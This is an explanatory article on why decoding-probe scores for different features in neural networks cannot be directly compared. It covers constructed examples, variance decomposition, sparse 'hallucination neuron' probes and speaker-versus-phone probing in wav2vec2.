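# Why decoding probes cannot directly compare features

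## What a decoding probe measures

A decoding probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers have used probes to look for the tense of a sentence in translation systems and the identity of the speaker in speech models. The method takes little compute, works on almost any network and yields a percentage score. This score measures how well the probe predicts the property, so a score of 95 for one property and 70 for another does not show that the first has a bigger presence in the network.

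A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one unit of input, such as a word or a short frame of sound, is that unit's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probes networks including the speech model wav2vec2, which has 12 main layers and produces 768 numbers for each frame at each of them. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, whereas a feature is a property of the input that people define and label without looking at the network, such as the tense of a verb or the number of words in a sentence.

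### The procedure

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the network as a function f that maps an input x to an output, and writes f_l(x) for the activations at layer l. The probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to a feature z. The probe's score depends on the probe, the network, the data used to train the network and the labelled data used to train the probe.

To probe for tense, researchers first freeze the network's weights so that training the probe cannot change them. They run a few thousand sentences labelled "past" or "present" through the network and store each sentence's activations at the chosen layer with its label. They train the probe on most of these pairs, and its accuracy on the rest is the score. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, with both tenses equally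 common. No verb form appeared in both sets, so memorising that "walked" is past would not help the probe on the test.

The probe is usually linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with one sum for each possible label, and the label with the largest sum is the prediction. Researchers find the weights in more than one way. A common choice is ridge regression, which picks the weights that give the smallest squared error while adding a penalty for large weights, so that the probe does not fit every accident of its training data. Regression needs numbers as targets, and one-hot encoding supplies them: with the classes noun, verb and adjective, a verb becomes (0, 1, 0). If X holds the training activations, one row per word, and Y the one-hot labels, the weights are

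W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A linear probe is useful, even though a more flexible one might score higher, because it shows whether a layer holds information in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person who has to run from the lion can use only the picture. Similarly, a later layer computes its activations from an earlier one and so cannot contain more information about the label, yet a linear probe often does better on the later layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio measured an error of 99% for a probe on the input pixels and 31% for one on the last block of layers they tested, because the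 layers had changed the form of information that was already in the pixels. A probe with no limit on its flexibility could in principle do as well on the pixels, so its score would not show this change. Neuroscientists call this difficulty "decoding from the retina".

The choice of held-out data also affects what a probe measures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider a classifier that tells cats from dogs using activity in a brain region. If it is tested on new recordings of responses to the same photographs, it will succeed even with activity from the retina, since any two photographs produce different patterns there. Only a test on photographs of other cats and dogs can show that the region separates the two categories.

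### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. If 90 of 100 words are nouns and 10 are verbs, a probe that always outputs "noun" has an accuracy of 90% without using the activations. That 90% is the majority baseline, the accuracy from always choosing the most common class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. The same probe gets 100% on nouns and 0% on verbs, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

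For a feature with numerical values, the usual measure is R², the fraction of the variance in those values that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the mean. If three sentences have 4, 6 and 8 words and the probe predicts 5, 6 and 7, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

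The baseline score from always guessing the most common answer varies a good deal from feature to feature. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016), it was 20.1% for sorting sentences into eight classes by length and 50% for the two-way tasks. Across the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues, it ranged from 0.5%, for picking which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, to 50%. The highest score one could reasonably expect also varied, because some sentences are ambiguous and some automatic labels are wrong. It was 100% for sentence length but about 81% for spotting a word that did not belong.

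### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity before anyone did so on artificial networks. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace the idea to imaging studies of the early 2000s, including one by Kamitani and Tong (2005) that recovered the orientation of what a person was looking at from a brain scan. This surprised people, as de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) explain in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, because each point of such a scan pools the activity of some 40,000 neurons, with all orientations mixed together. But single points responded very slightly more to some orientations than to others, and a linear classifier could combine these small differences.

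In 2015 and 2016 several groups applied the idea to neural networks. Alain and Bengio called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Adi and colleagues applied the same procedure to vectors representing whole sentences, testing for the sentence's length, its words and their order. Conneau and colleagues extended this to ten features, from sentence length to whether the subject is singular or plural, and published their data.

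Decoding probes are still the standard tool. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), for a word's lexeme (the base word, so that "walk" and "walked" count as the same) and its inflection (past tense, plural and so on). In English, linear probes for the lexeme had an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and became less accurate with depth, while those for inflection stayed near 0.9 or above in all layers. Li and Subramani suggest that the models keep information about grammatical form across layers but retain less about which word it is. This is a claim about what happens inside the model, which the accuracies alone do not establish.

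### Four readings of a high score

A high score directly supports only the claim that a probe of this kind can predict the feature from the activations, on data like these. Researchers have often claimed more. Belinkov found that they used "quality", "readability" and "usability" to describe what a good score shows, often without defining the terms. Conneau and colleagues, for example, took a probe's success to mean that the network "is storing readable tense information". People attach at least three further claims to a score, and each needs its own evidence.

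Successful decoding doesn't show that the network represents the feature as such, because the probe may be using a correlated feature. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search for the brain's representation of ripeness in apples, in an experiment where the ripe apples are red and the unripe ones green. Activity that tracks only colour will predict ripeness in this experiment, but would fail to predict it for a variety that stays green when ripe.

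Adi and colleagues built sentence vectors by averaging word vectors, and a probe could predict sentence length from them with 45 to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20.1%. An average doesn't explicitly include the number of words, but the more word vectors are averaged, the more they cancel out and the smaller the norm of the result tends to be. Adi and colleagues believe this accounts for much of the probe's accuracy. The score is real, but it seems odd to call this a representation of sentence length.

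Another claim is that the feature accounts for much of the activations. Pohl and colleagues define two quantities that the word "encodes" can refer to, sensitivity and specificity. Entropy, H, measures how much something varies, in bits. The information shared by a feature s and a response r, I(s; r), is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the fraction of the feature's variation that the response determines. Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the fraction of the response's variation that the feature determines. A feature with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. If the activations have an entropy of 10 bits and determine the feature without error, sensitivity is 1, the maximum, and specificity is 0.1. A decoding probe gives an estimate related to sensitivity, so its score would be the same whatever the other nine bits concerned.

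The last claim is that the network uses the feature, meaning that its output would change if the feature were missing from the activations. De-Wit and colleagues object that brain research tends to treat the experimenter as the receiver of a signal, when what matters is whether the rest of the brain receives it. An outside classifier may detect a difference in activity that has no effect downstream. The same holds for artificial networks. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were random and which could not yet do its task. The probes' test error still fell from 8% on the raw images to 2% on the random layers. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained networks on data where the feature had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict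 the feature from those networks.

### Why two scores do not compare

Alain and Bengio, who compared probes to thermometers, predicted the same labels from each layer. The difficulty of the labels was therefore constant, so they could attribute a drop in error from one layer to the next to the layers themselves. Probes for two different features at the same layer predict different labels, so their errors are on different scales, and there is no known way to convert between them.

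Decoding scores for different features are hard to compare partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Li and Subramani concede that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, and that many of the errors fall on rare words, so task difficulty could explain some of the gap between their two features. Subtracting the baseline from each score and dividing by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score puts every feature on a range from 0 to 1, which removes the crudest distortions. But a corrected score still measures how much of the feature the activations determine, so the scores for two features are fractions of different things. Measuring how much of the activations each feature determines requires putting the activations in the denominator, for instance with an encoding probe, a regression that predicts activations from features.

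The other problem is that a probe can predict one feature from another that is correlated with it. The average of a sentence's word vectors is the same whatever order the words come in. Yet when Adi and colleagues gave a probe this average and the vectors of two words from the sentence, it correctly predicted which word came first 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to some words tending to come before others in English, so that the words themselves help predict their order.

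Careful choice of test sentences removes only some of these correlations. Conneau and colleagues chose sentences in which the depth of the grammatical tree did not correlate with sentence length, and in the tense task they used different verb forms for training and testing. A simple classifier given only the set of words in each sentence still reached 77.7% on tense, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore predict the main verb's tense well without any information about which verb is the main one. This is a bigger problem for comparing features than one inflated score would be, because the same pattern in the activations may produce both of the scores being compared.

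Belinkov groups the weaknesses of probing into five categories: what to compare a score with, which classifier to use, the gap between correlation and causation, the difference between a task and the dataset that represents it, and the need to choose the feature in advance. The lack of a scale belongs to the first. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low, then reviews possible comparisons, including majority baselines, estimates of human performance, networks with random weights, and control tasks, where the probe has to learn random labels. These help researchers judge how much a score reflects the activations and how much it reflects the probe, but none of them converts the score into a share of the activations. The choice of classifier adds to the difficulty, because changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two networks even on a single feature.

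Correlation between features belongs to several of these categories at once. How strongly a verb correlates with its neighbours depends on the collection of sentences, and the correlation might be weaker in another collection. This correlation is also one reason a probe's success does not show what the network relies on. Having to choose features in advance makes the problem worse, because researchers can hold constant only the features that someone has thought of and labelled. In the apple experiment, a researcher who had not recorded colour would conclude that the brain area responds to ripeness, and nothing in the data would contradict that conclusion.

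## A constructed example in which the contributions are known

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand how much each feature contributes to the activations, so there is nothing to check a method's answer against. In four small constructed examples, the contributions are known because each example starts from a formula for the activations. Each has only one or two activations per word, and every feature takes the values −1 and +1 equally often. A feature contributes to an activation if changing the feature's value, while keeping the rest of the formula fixed, changes the activation.

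### A feature that contributes nothing

Many words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category. Shen and colleagues point out that a probe for grammatical category might therefore be using information about the word's identity. In a minimal version, W is +1 for one group of words and −1 for another, G is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and W and G agree for 90% of words. Their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The network has a single activation, x = W.

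A probe that outputs the sign of x predicts W with 100% accuracy and G with 90%, against a baseline of 50%. A researcher who tested only G would probably conclude that the network encodes grammatical category, although G does not appear in the formula.

An encoding probe that predicts x from W and G together does better. The best fit is 1 × W + 0 × G, which has no error, so the unexplained variance (1 − R²) is 0. It stays at 0 if we leave out G. If we leave out W, we can predict x only from G. Of every 50 words with G = +1, 45 have x = +1 and 5 have x = −1, so the best prediction is the average of x, 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 for each of the 45 words and 3.24 for each of the 5, which adds up to 18, or 0.36 per word. Words with G = −1 give the same result. Since x has a variance of 1, the unexplained variance rises from 0 to 0.36. The rise caused by leaving out a feature is called its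 ablation gap, which is 0.36 for W and 0 for G.

The gap for G is 0 only because the regression also includes W. Reversing the direction of the regression is not enough, since a regression of x on G alone explains 64% of the variance, which is as misleading as the decoding score.

The gap for W is also lower than one might expect, given that W determines x completely. *Feature Importance* (2023), which compares ways of measuring how much each variable matters in a regression, explains this with a formula. The loss from leaving out a variable is its squared coefficient multiplied by the part of its variance that the other variables cannot predict. For W this is 1² × 0.36, and for G it is 0² × 0.36. If W and G always agreed, the gap for W would be 0 as well. *Feature Importance* calls such a zero technically correct, since leaving out one of two identical variables does not reduce accuracy.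 So an ablation gap measures what a feature adds to the other features in the regression, and a small gap can mean either that the feature contributes little or that another feature predicts it well.

### Features on different scales

Correlation isn't needed for decoding scores and contributions to come apart. Let A and B be independent features, and let the network have two activations:

x₁ = 10A + noise, x₂ = 0.1B

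where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. A probe predicts B perfectly from the sign of x₂. It predicts A from the sign of x₁, which is wrong whenever the noise exceeds 10 in the direction opposite to A. This happens for 16% of words, so the accuracy is 84%.

The variance of x₁ is 200, of which 100 comes from A and 100 from the noise. The variance of x₂ is 0.01, all of it from B. The total variance is 200.01, so A explains about 50% of it and B about 0.005%, even though B has the higher decoding score.

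Decoding accuracy depends on the size of a feature's effect relative to the noise that obscures it, while the feature's share of variance depends on the size of that effect relative to everything else in the activations. Adding noise with a standard deviation of just 0.1 to x₂ would lower the accuracy for B to 84% too, but would hardly change any of the shares.

It would be tempting to conclude that the share of variance is the right measure and the decoding score the wrong one. But suppose we multiply x₂ by 1,000, so that x₂ = 100B. Its variance is now 10,000 out of a total of 10,200, and B's share is 98%. A's share has fallen to 1%, although nothing about A or x₁ has changed. Another common choice is to divide each activation by its standard deviation, so that both have a variance of 1. This gives a third answer:

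| Scale of the activations | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first defined | 84% | 100% | 50% | 0.005% |
| x₂ multiplied by 1,000 | 84% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| Each divided by its standard deviation | 84% | 100% | 25% | 50% |

The accuracies stay the same because a linear probe can undo the change of scale. If x₂ is 1,000 times larger, a weight 1,000 times smaller gives the same prediction. This is exactly true only for a probe without a penalty on its weights. For example, a ridge regression that predicts B from x₂, with 1,000 words and λ = 100, needs a weight of 10 on the original scale to predict B exactly, but the penalty reduces the weight to 1,000 × 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.01 + 100) = 0.91. Its predictions are about ±0.09 when they should be ±1, and R² is only 0.17. After x₂ is multiplied by 1,000, the regression needs a weight of only 0.01,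 so the penalty hardly matters and R² is almost 1. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, because the sign of the prediction is correct in both cases.

B's share cannot by itself show how much B matters to what the network does, because the share depends on the scale of x₂. The next layer multiplies x₂ by a weight, so a network whose x₂ was 1,000 times larger and whose next weight was 1,000 times smaller would produce the same output for every input. B's share would be 0.005% in the original network and 98% in the rescaled one. One can defend using the original scale because it describes the activations the network actually produces. On that scale, if two words differ in both A and B, nearly all of the distance between their activations comes from A and the noise.

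This choice is easy to make without noticing. A researcher with hundreds of activations can add up the squared errors over all of them and divide by the total variance, which gives the most weight to the activations with the largest variance. The researcher can also compute R² for each activation and take the average, which is equivalent to dividing each activation by its standard deviation. People call both results "variance explained". Two features measured by the same procedure on the same layer are on a common scale, but which one scores higher may depend on the procedure, as it does for A and B.

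### Features that overlap

In the example with x = W, only one of the correlated features contributed. If both contribute equally, then x = W + G. With the same correlation of 0.8 between W and G, the variance of x is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. The covariance of x with W is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so W alone explains 1.8² / 3.6 = 90% of the variance. G alone also explains 90%, and the two together explain 100%.

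The two figures of 90% add up to far more than 100% because they count the same variance twice. The usual way to separate it uses three regressions, one with each feature alone and one with both. Writing R²(W), R²(G) and R²(W, G) for the variance they explain,

unique variance of W = R²(W, G) − R²(G)

unique variance of G = R²(W, G) − R²(W)

shared variance = R²(W) + R²(G) − R²(W, G)

The three parts add up to R²(W, G). Here each feature has a unique variance of 10%, and the remaining 80% is shared. The unique variance equals the ablation gap when there are no other features in the regression. With more features, the variance that two of them share beyond all the others is the gap from leaving out both, minus the gaps from leaving out each one alone. Shen and colleagues run joint ablations of this kind as well as single ones.

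Shared variance can be negative, even though the word "shared" suggests an amount that two features have in common. Let x = W − G. For the 90% of words where W and G agree, x is 0, and for the other 10% it is +2 or −2. Each feature alone explains 10% of the variance, since we can infer little about whether G agrees from knowing that W is +1. Together they determine x exactly and so explain 100%. The shared variance is therefore 10% + 10% − 100% = −80%, and each feature's unique variance is 90%.

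For any activation of the form x = aW + bG, where r is the correlation between W and G,

shared variance = (2abr + r²(a² + b²)) / (a² + b² + 2abr)

The term 2abr is negative when positively correlated features push the activation in opposite directions. Their effects then partly cancel, so a regression on only one of them misses most of that feature's effect. Shared variance is best thought of as the result of a subtraction. It is positive when one feature can replace the other in the regression, and negative when both must be included to show their effects.

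Decoding ranks these activations in the opposite order. A probe predicts W from x = W + G with 95% accuracy, although W's unique variance there is 10%. It is right for the 90% of words where x is +2 or −2 and for half of those where x is 0. When x = W − G, W's unique variance is 90%, but the probe has to guess for the 90% of words where x is 0, so its accuracy is 55%, barely above chance.

A researcher who wants a single number for each feature has to decide what to do with the shared part. Ablation gaps leave it out, so they do not add up to the total. In x = W + G, they add up to only 20%, although the two features explain the activation completely. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises leave-one-out measures for this, and proponents of Shapley values offer them as a solution. A feature's Shapley value is the average rise in R² when that feature is added to the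 regression, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. In x = W + G, W adds 90% if it enters first and 10% if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 50%. With two features, the Shapley value is always the feature's unique variance plus half of the shared variance.

| Feature and activation | Decoding accuracy | Explained alone | Unique variance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
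| W in x = W | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| G in x = W | 90% | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| W or G in x = W + G | 95% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| W or G in x = W − G | 55% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Shapley values add up to the total, and they avoid giving two important but nearly identical features scores close to zero. But when x = W, G gets 32% although it contributes nothing, because the average includes the order in which G enters first and stands in for W, as it does in a decoding probe. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that near-zero scores also return when many variables are correlated. If d variables are perfectly correlated, each receives 1/d of the credit, which approaches zero as d grows. According to the paper, an infinitely wide confidence interval would be more appropriate here, because no data could show which of the identical variables matters.

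Leaving the shared part undivided seems better for comparing features in a network. "10% unique to W, 10% unique to G and 80% shared" is less convenient than "50% each", but it shows how much cannot be assigned to either feature from the data. However, the number of parts grows quickly with the number of features. Five features give 31 parts and require 31 regressions. Researchers with many features therefore tend to settle for ablation gaps, which need only one more regression than there are features.

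### Why weights are not contributions

In all three activations built from W and G, a regression of x on both features recovers the formula exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 0, 1 and 1, or 1 and −1. This makes it tempting to read contributions off the weights, and people often do so with decoding probes too, treating the activations with the largest weights as the place where the network keeps the feature. One more example shows why this fails. Let

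x₁ = A + n, x₂ = n

where n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe that uses only x₁ predicts A with 69% accuracy. One that uses only x₂ is at 50%, because x₂ is independent of A. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly A, so the best linear probe has weights of 1 and −1 and makes no errors. Half of the total weight falls on an activation that carries no information about the feature. If x₂ were n/10, its weight would be −10, ten times the size of the weight on the activation that does carry the information.

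Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this case to open *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their version, one sensor records a brain signal together with a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Non-zero weights on both sensors imply only that at least one of them picks up the signal.

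For linear probes they also derive a correction. If w is the vector of weights, Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the activations, and v the variance of the probe's output, then the pattern

p = Σw / v

describes how strongly each activation varies with that output. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 4. With w = (1, −1), the first entry of Σw is 5 − 4 = 1 and the second is 4 − 4 = 0. The variance of the output is 1, so p = (1, 0), which correctly puts A in x₁ only. An encoding probe that predicts x₁ and x₂ from A has the same coefficients.

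Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels that mixed a weak signal with a stronger distractor and noise. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalising the weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 or more. The classifiers also put large weights on a group of channels that contained the distractor but none of the signal, consistently enough that these weights would have passed a significance test.

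The correction handles noise shared by several activations, but it cannot separate correlated features, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the feature. When x = W, the covariance between x and G is 0.8, so the corrected pattern would still show G in x even though G contributes nothing to x.

Weights in encoding probes can also mislead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that, in both encoding and decoding models, a weight reflects what a predictor adds in the context of all the others. They imagine a brain region that responds only to faces and an encoding model that has no feature for faces. Features unrelated to faces may then get large weights because together they capture the settings in which faces tend to appear. Penalties also distort the weights. If we fit x = W by ridge regression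 on W and G, with 1,000 words and λ = 100, the coefficients are 0.81 and 0.14, whereas the formula has 1 and 0. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting how well a model predicts rather than its weights. Even then, good predictions do not uniquely support the chosen features, since other sets of features can fit equally well.

### Sparse probes and "hallucination neurons"

An L1 penalty makes it look as though a probe has located a feature in a few places. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it sets most of them to exactly zero. Suppose two activations are both equal to A. Any two nonnegative weights that add up to 1 predict A perfectly, and the L1 penalty is the same for all of them, whether they are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. Small accidents in the training data then determine which activation gets the weight. The ridge penalty uses the squares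 of the weights, so it is half as large for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, and the weight is spread over both activations.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 probe to look for the neurons (single units inside a model's layers) behind hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered trivia questions, and trained the probe to tell false answers from correct ones using these measurements. In each of six models, the probe selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. On the trivia questions, the selected neurons predicted false answers with 70 to 84% accuracy, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of neurons chosen at random. Amplifying the selected neurons, which Gao and colleagues named H-Neurons, generally made the models more likely to accept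 false premises and follow harmful instructions.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, asked whether other neurons could have been selected instead. They applied a stricter version of the procedure to Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 such neurons, using three sets of questions. The probes selected 22 neurons in total, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. This alone is weak evidence, because with so many neurons to compare, one picked at random might well have such a correlation too.

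They also refitted the probe on random resamples of the same data. On average, only 45 to 69% of the neurons selected in either of two fits were selected in both. When they switched from an L1 penalty to a squared one, between 0 and 25% of the selected neurons were still among those with the largest weights. The probes trained on biomedical questions and on general web questions selected no neurons in common. Yet the probe trained on web questions also worked on the biomedical ones, ranking a false answer above a correct one about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. Information about hallucination therefore seems to be available from many different sets of neurons, and a sparse probe returns only one of them.

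Cavus and colleagues conclude that their results support detection but not unique localisation. They also report that the neurons have a causal effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Switching off the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not have depended on which neurons they chose. Both models they tested are also from the Gemma family, and other models may have fewer interchangeable neurons.

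## Speaker identity and speech sounds in wav2vec2

Wav2vec2 learns from untranscribed speech recordings by predicting short stretches of audio hidden during training. Linear probes can predict both the speaker and the speech sound, or phone, from its activations. Shen and colleagues obtained a balanced accuracy of 94.5% for the speaker and 70.3% for the phone, each at the probe's best layer. They argue that these accuracies don't establish which feature matters more to the activations. When they instead predicted the activations from the features, speaker identity accounted for less than the phones did.

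### Decoding scores by layer

The recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings that Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe in *Librispeech*. Shen and colleagues used its 100-hour training portion. They randomly sampled up to 15 frames from each utterance and dropped the silent ones, which left about 230,000 frames. They trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, with every speaker in both the training and test sets.

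The speaker labels come from LibriSpeech's records. The phone labels come from a separate network, presented in *High-Fidelity Neural Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (Churchwell, Morrison and Pardo, 2024). For every frame, this network estimates the probability of each of 40 classes, including silence.

Shen and colleagues report these balanced accuracies for the base version of wav2vec2, where layer 0 is the input to the first of the 12 main layers:

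| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 69.7% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 7 | 47.3% | 69.0% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| 11 | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

The phone score rises to about 70% by layer 5, stays near there until layer 9 and then drops. The speaker score peaks at layer 3, falls by a third in the middle of the network and reaches its maximum at the end. Comparing the highest speaker score, 94.5%, with the highest phone score, 70.3%, therefore means comparing layer 12 with layer 9. Phones score higher in layers 5 to 9, and speakers score higher in all the others. A researcher who had tested only layer 6 would have found 45.7% for speakers and 69.8% for phones.

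Other groups have found much of this pattern. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) probed the same English network with 40 speakers, along with versions trained on French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Phone accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4, lower in layers 5 to 9, and erratic at layer 11. Earlier work had also found odd behaviour at layer 11 in the English network.

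The high speaker score at layer 12 is less certain. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* that speaker accuracy in the late layers of wav2vec2 was lower than in a network with random weights. But they may have tested a different network. They call theirs "base-960h", and Shen and colleagues list a checkpoint of that name as tuned for speech recognition. Such tuning tends to make speakers harder to decode.

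The two groups may also have divided their data differently. Mohamed and colleagues trained the speaker probe on half of each speaker's utterances and tested it on the other half. Shen and colleagues describe their split as random and stratified by speaker, but don't specify whether they kept all frames from one utterance in the same set. If frames from one utterance appear in both the training and test sets, the probe could get a high score from properties of the recording, such as background noise, that have little to do with the voice.

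### Why the two scores have different scales

The speaker probe has many more labels than the phone probe. The 100-hour portion has 251 speakers, 126 men and 125 women (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023, *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*). There are 39 phones with silence removed.

Suppose each probe narrows every frame down to two equally likely labels and picks one at random. Both then have 50% accuracy. But the speaker probe has ruled out 249 labels and the phone probe only 37, so the speaker probe has extracted more information.

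The speaker labels are also more evenly distributed. Panayotov and colleagues limited each reader in this portion to 25 minutes. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) gives the portion's total length as 100.6 hours, an average of 24 minutes per reader, so nearly all readers must be close to the limit. The entropy of the speaker label is therefore close to its maximum of log₂ 251, or about 8 bits.

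The maximum for phones is log₂ 39, or 5.3 bits, but the true figure is lower because some phones are much rarer than others. Churchwell and colleagues mention that the vowel in "father" occurs far more often than the consonant in the middle of "measure". Plain and balanced accuracy therefore differ more for phones than for speakers. At layer 9, plain accuracy for phones is 76.4%, about six points above balanced accuracy, while for speakers at layer 12 the two measures differ by less than one point.

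The labels also change at different rates. A speaker label stays the same for a whole utterance, and each layer of wav2vec2 combines information from many frames, so the activations for one frame can reflect several seconds of the same voice. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that speaker accuracy rose with depth even in their networks with random weights because later layers may in effect average over the utterance. Phones change several times a second, so averaging over a long stretch of speech would blur them together. A frame at the boundary between two phones also contains some of each.

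Finally, the phone labels are less reliable than the speaker labels. Panayotov and colleagues left out audiobook genres that usually have several readers and used software to find any remaining recordings with more than one reader, so few speaker labels should be wrong. The phone labels are another network's estimates, so a probe that predicts the true phone is marked wrong wherever that network made a mistake. The best achievable score for phones is probably below 100%, but nobody knows by how much, because systematic labelling errors may be as easy to predict as correct labels.

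### Correcting for chance

One of these differences is easy to adjust for, by putting each score on the range from chance to perfect prediction:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For balanced accuracy, chance is 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.4% for 251 speakers and 2.6% for 39 phones. The corrected scores are

speaker: (0.945 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004) = 94.5%

phone: (0.703 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.026) = 69.5%

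The correction lowers the phone score by less than one point and leaves the speaker score unchanged to one decimal place. With this many classes, guessing contributes little to either score.

The corrected scores do support a limited comparison. Speakers are easier to predict at their best layer than phones are at theirs, even though there are six times as many speakers to choose from. Gubian and colleagues reason similarly about lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin and Thai. Their probes were nearly always less accurate for tones than for phones, although each language had only 4 to 6 tones and 38 to 51 phones. They conclude that a linear classifier has more difficulty extracting tones. This is reasonable as a conclusion about prediction, but it doesn't establish how much of the activations tones account for.

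An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that even a fair comparison of decoding scores can put features' contributions in the wrong order. They used 40 speakers and 39 phones, so chance was almost the same for both. A linear probe on the activations of CPC-big, another speech model, had an error of 0.45% for speakers and 25.18% for phones.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the activations for every combination of speaker and phone and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Of the top 13 directions, ten matched only directions that separate phones, one matched only a direction that separates speakers, and two matched both kinds. They conclude that the activations vary much less between speakers than between phones. Averaging removes the variation within each combination, so the result does not measure either feature's share of the total variance. Still, it is hard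 to reconcile with the idea that the easier feature to decode is the larger one.

Speaker identity has a small effect on the activations, but it can still be easy to decode because that effect lies mostly in directions where phones cause little variation. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the speaker directions from the activations. The error in decoding speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the error in decoding phones rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. Feature B in the constructed example was easy to decode for the same reason.

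### Predicting the activations from the features

*Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes how neuroscientists fit models in both directions between stimuli and brain activity. Encoding models predict brain activity from features of a stimulus. In *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, 11 people listened to more than two hours of stories in a brain scanner. The researchers described the stories by acoustic, phonemic and semantic features, and used penalised linear regression to predict the signal at each point of the brain from these features. They then compared how well each kind of feature predicted new data.

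Such comparisons can distinguish brain regions. *Identifying musical pieces from fMRI data using encoding and decoding models* cites a study in which a model based on visual features predicted early visual areas best, while a model based on meaning outperformed it in an area further forward. Both models used the same pictures and brain data.

Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoding models for comparing features in artificial networks too. Two sets of features might be equally decodable even though one explains much more of the variation in the activations. If phonetic features predict a layer's activations better than syntactic features do, Ivanova and colleagues would conclude that the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also think that encoding models constrain theories more strongly, because they make predictions about the whole space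 of activity patterns.

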